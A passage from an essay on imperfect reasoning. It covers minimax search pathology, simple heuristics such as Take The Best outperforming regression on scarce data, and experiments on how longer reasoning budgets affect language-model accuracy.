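| 10 | 53% |

A coin toss would be right 50 per cent of the time. As the search gets deeper, the two moves become more likely to look the same, in which case the program has to choose at random. Nau proved that for almost every way of estimating positions, and for all but finitely many of the games he defined, the chance of a right choice tends to that of random play. This result is about a limit, so by itself it implies nothing about a search of four moves. But Nau also calculated curves for searches of up to 16 moves, and in the example above the decline begins at once.

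Nau assumed that a program's errors about different positions are independent. But neighbouring positions in chess are alike. For example, a player who is a queen ahead will usually still be a queen ahead after the next move. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, Nau later simulated games with strong dependence between neighbouring positions and found that this could make the effect disappear. Zuckerman and colleagues report that in chess, checkers and other popular games, programs that search deeper almost always play better.

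Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, shows that dependence isn't the only possible explanation. Luštrek gave each position a real number for its value, instead of "won" or "lost", and added random errors of the same typical size at every depth. Looking further ahead then helped. If the game is level now, nearby positions will be nearly level too, but many distant ones will be clearly won or lost, and the program is less likely to misjudge those. If its errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one pawn, it will misjudge which side is ahead 38 per cent of the time when the true lead is 0.3 pawns, but about once in 700 times when the lead is three pawns.

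The harmful effect returned when Luštrek allowed only a few different values, and it was more likely when each position offered many moves. Luštrek also found it outside artificial games, in programs that find paths across maps from commercial computer games, where it was common but not strong. One reason was that a program looking further ahead also planned less often. In 2010 Nau, Luštrek and colleagues wrote in *When is it better not to look ahead?* that it was still an open question which combinations of factors matter most.

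Minimax is therefore a counterexample to the idea that coming closer to the ideal always makes a reasoner better. It plays perfectly when it searches to the end of the game, but in some games a program that searches almost to the end plays worse than one that looks a single move ahead. Chess programmers were right to search deeper, but their reason was the record of earlier programs. They could not infer that an incomplete search would play well from the fact that a complete one plays perfectly.

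### Simple rules and scarce data

Todd and Gigerenzer claim that a simple rule can beat a complex one even when extra information is free. This claim rests largely on tests of Take The Best, a rule that decides between two options using the first clue that favours either. The tests mainly compared it with multiple regression, a standard statistical method that uses every clue and chooses the weights that best fit the data.

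*Homo Heuristicus* (Gigerenzer and Brighton, 2009) reviews tests that Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein ran in 1999 on 20 data sets from psychology, biology, sociology and economics, ten of them from a textbook on regression. Each task was to say which of two things scored higher on some measure, such as which of two Chicago high schools had the higher dropout rate. The researchers fitted each method to half the data and tested it on the rest. Take The Best was right 71 per cent of the time, tallying (which just counts the clues on each side) 69 per cent, and regression 68 per cent. Take The Best used 2.4 clues on average, and the other two methods used 7.7.

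The differences are small, but they surprised experts. When Gigerenzer and Brighton asked audiences to guess how Take The Best would compare with regression, experienced decision theorists consistently expected it to do 5 to 10 percentage points worse. Brighton later tested it on judging which of two cities is larger, against methods that included decision trees and one that compares each new case with the most similar old one. Take The Best was more accurate at every sample size he tried.

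Regression does fit the data it has already seen more closely. It does worse on new data because some of what it has fitted is accidental. Statisticians divide the error of a prediction into three parts:

total error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far off a method's predictions are on average, over all the samples it might have seen. Variance is how much the predictions change from sample to sample. Noise is the variation in outcomes that no method can predict.

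A biased method can be more accurate than an unbiased one when data are limited. Suppose a coin's true chance of heads is 0.6. Someone who ignores the tosses and always estimates 0.5 has a bias of 0.1 and no variance, so her squared error is 0.01. The straight rule, which estimates the observed frequency, has no bias, but its variance after n tosses is 0.24/n, so its expected squared error is larger than hers with fewer than 24 tosses. With ten tosses, she does better on average by ignoring them, even though only the straight rule converges to the true chance as the number of tosses grows.

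These results concern scarce data rather than scarce computation. A laptop can fit a regression to a few hundred cases in a fraction of a second, so lack of time was no reason to prefer Take The Best. More data can reverse the result. Parpart, Jones and Love (2018), in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors*, retested both methods on one of the 20 data sets. The task was to say which of two houses sold for more. Take The Best did better than regression after 20 training comparisons and worse after 100.

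Parpart and colleagues also dispute that ignoring information is ever the best policy. They prove that the simple rules are what a Bayesian would follow in the limit of an infinitely strong prior, which no amount of data could change. In their model of tallying, the prior favours small weights and the reasoner already knows which option each clue supports. As the prior becomes stronger, the weights shrink towards zero and become more nearly equal, and with equal weights the Bayesian just counts clues. As the prior becomes weaker, the method approaches ordinary regression. A second model, with a prior against overlapping clues, produces Take The Best in the same way.

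The researchers then tried priors of every strength on the same 20 data sets. They trained the tallying model on 10, 20 or 115 comparisons and repeated each test on 1,000 random divisions of the data. In all 20 data sets, a prior of intermediate strength did better than either extreme. The second model also did best with intermediate priors.

The coin example shows why. Suppose the chance of heads is 0.6, and the reasoner adds k imaginary tosses, half of them heads, to the real ones. With k = 0 she uses the straight rule, and as k grows without bound her estimate approaches the fixed guess of 0.5. After 24 real tosses, the expected squared error is 0.01 at both extremes and 0.005 with k = 24, which is the best choice of k for any number of real tosses.

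But adding 24 imaginary tosses is right only for that coin. If the chance of heads were 0.9, she should add less than one. Parpart and colleagues showed that a better method than the simple rule exists in each of the 20 environments, but a person in a new environment has to choose the strength of her prior before she knows how well it will work. They also leave open whether the brain has enough computing capacity to use the intermediate methods. If it doesn't, people may use simple rules to approximate those methods with less computation.

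Both sides can accept the tests as a case of the second best. Ideal reasoners use all the available clues and start with suitable priors. A reasoner who uses all the clues without a useful prior, as in ordinary regression, can do worse than one who also lacks a useful prior but ignores some of the clues. With the right prior, using more of the clues helps again.

### Language models with more room to reason

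Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can let them write more or less. The length is usually measured in tokens, pieces of text that are often a little shorter than a word. Reasoning for longer resembles searching deeper in chess, but a chess search is perfect if it reaches the end of the game, while no general theorem guarantees that a language model will get the right answer if it reasons for long enough. Researchers have therefore had to find out by experiment what longer reasoning does.

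In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes models less accurate. In one, they told a model that it had an apple and an orange, inserted as many as five irrelevant pieces of mathematics or computer code, and asked how many fruits it had. They requested reasoning budgets from zero to about 16,000 tokens, although the actual length followed the request only loosely. With the mathematical distractions, Claude Opus 4 was right nearly 100 per cent of the time without long reasoning and 85 to 90 per cent of the time with it. With the code, its accuracy fell to about 80 per cent. OpenAI's o3 improved on the code version as it reasoned for longer.

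In another task, models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Study hours were the best clue, with a correlation of 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, and its predictions got worse. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this. As with the simple rules, using more of the clues made predictions worse when the model had too little evidence about how to weigh them.

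The results for logic puzzles were less regular. Claude Opus 4 solved more of them as its reasoning budget rose, then fewer, then more again. On several standard arithmetic tests, longer reasoning did not reduce accuracy, so Gema and colleagues had to build their own tasks to find the effect.

They also let models choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On the fruit question with five mathematical distractions, DeepSeek R1 got 70 per cent of its shortest answers right and 30 per cent of its longest. This is weaker evidence that longer reasoning causes mistakes, since a model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong. The falls in Claude Opus 4's accuracy don't have this problem, because the researchers set its reasoning budgets.

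Other studies have found large gains. *s1* (2025) reports a model that solved 57 per cent of the problems from a 2024 American mathematics competition using about 7,300 tokens per problem. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) concludes that generating many answers, or dividing computation well between problems, can substantially improve reasoning. Small models with enough extra computation sometimes do better than much larger ones.

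*s1* also describes a way to control the length of a model's reasoning. If the model tries to finish early, the program adds the word "Wait", and when the budget runs out, it forces the model to answer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) used this technique with budgets from 500 to 16,000 tokens, in steps of 500. Up to about 7,000 tokens, extra reasoning corrected more answers than it spoiled. Beyond that, it spoiled more than it corrected, and this began sooner on easy problems. The experiment didn't let models stop when they were ready, so it may overstate the harm to models that can. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) examines the same problem by finding where a correct answer first appears in a model's reasoning and checking whether the model later abandons it.

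A falling curve can also appear when no answer is getting worse. Suppose a model works on 60 easy problems and 40 hard ones. If we interrupted it after 2,000 tokens, it would get 90 per cent of the easy problems and 20 per cent of the hard ones right, or 62 per cent overall. By 4,000 tokens it has finished the easy problems and, if interrupted then, would get 35 per cent of the hard ones right. Its accuracy on unfinished problems has fallen from 62 to 35 per cent, although it has improved on the hard problems and done no worse on the easy ones.

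*Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (November 2026) found that accuracy fell with length in its tests because harder problems take longer. In two small models, accuracy on unfinished problems fell after about 2,000 tokens. But reasoning still in progress became more accurate between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens, by 8.5 percentage points in a model with 1.5 billion parameters and by 20 points in one with 7 billion. The margins of error were wide (2 to 15 points and 13 to 28), but both ranges were above zero. Among finished answers, accuracy fell by about 9 points for every extra 512 tokens. The same pattern appeared in four more models, including one from 2026, and in tests with budgets of up to 16,384 tokens. Most of the problems came from MATH-500, a set of competition questions. They contained no deliberate distractions, so the results don't contradict what Gema and colleagues found with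 questions about apples and oranges.

### Extending a measured curve

These curves end at about 7,000 or 16,000 tokens, and most come from small models or models released in 2025. Someone who wants to predict what a newer model would do with a million tokens has to assume that whatever shaped the curve so far will still apply. A theorem covers every budget for which its assumptions hold, including budgets nobody has tried. *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025) describes one such theorem, for a model that generates many answers and chooses between them in a knockout tournament. The chance of failure falls as a fixed power of the amount of computation. To rely on this result, a user still has to check that the assumptions hold for her model.

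The same survey reports that, in experiments with repeated answers, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of answers, so each doubling adds about the same amount. This pattern must end by the time performance reaches 100 per cent. A model that scores 50 per cent with one answer and gains 5 points with each doubling would get there at 1,024 answers. The survey adds that nobody has found a general law for how performance depends on this kind of computation.

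*s1* suggests that a method whose accuracy kept increasing would reach 100 per cent in the limit. This is true if the gains stay above some fixed size, but not necessarily if they keep shrinking. The earlier reasoner who samples before choosing gains less from each further pair of samples, and her accuracy never passes 70 per cent. The methods that *s1* measured levelled off, or stopped working when the model ran out of space for its reasoning.

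Assuming that a decline will continue is equally risky. A researcher who had stopped measuring Claude Opus 4 on logic puzzles halfway through would have concluded that further reasoning made it worse and missed the recovery. Within the measured range, however, a curve can be more useful than a limit theorem. A person with 4,000 tokens for each problem can see roughly how much the last thousand help, as long as her model and problems resemble those in the test.
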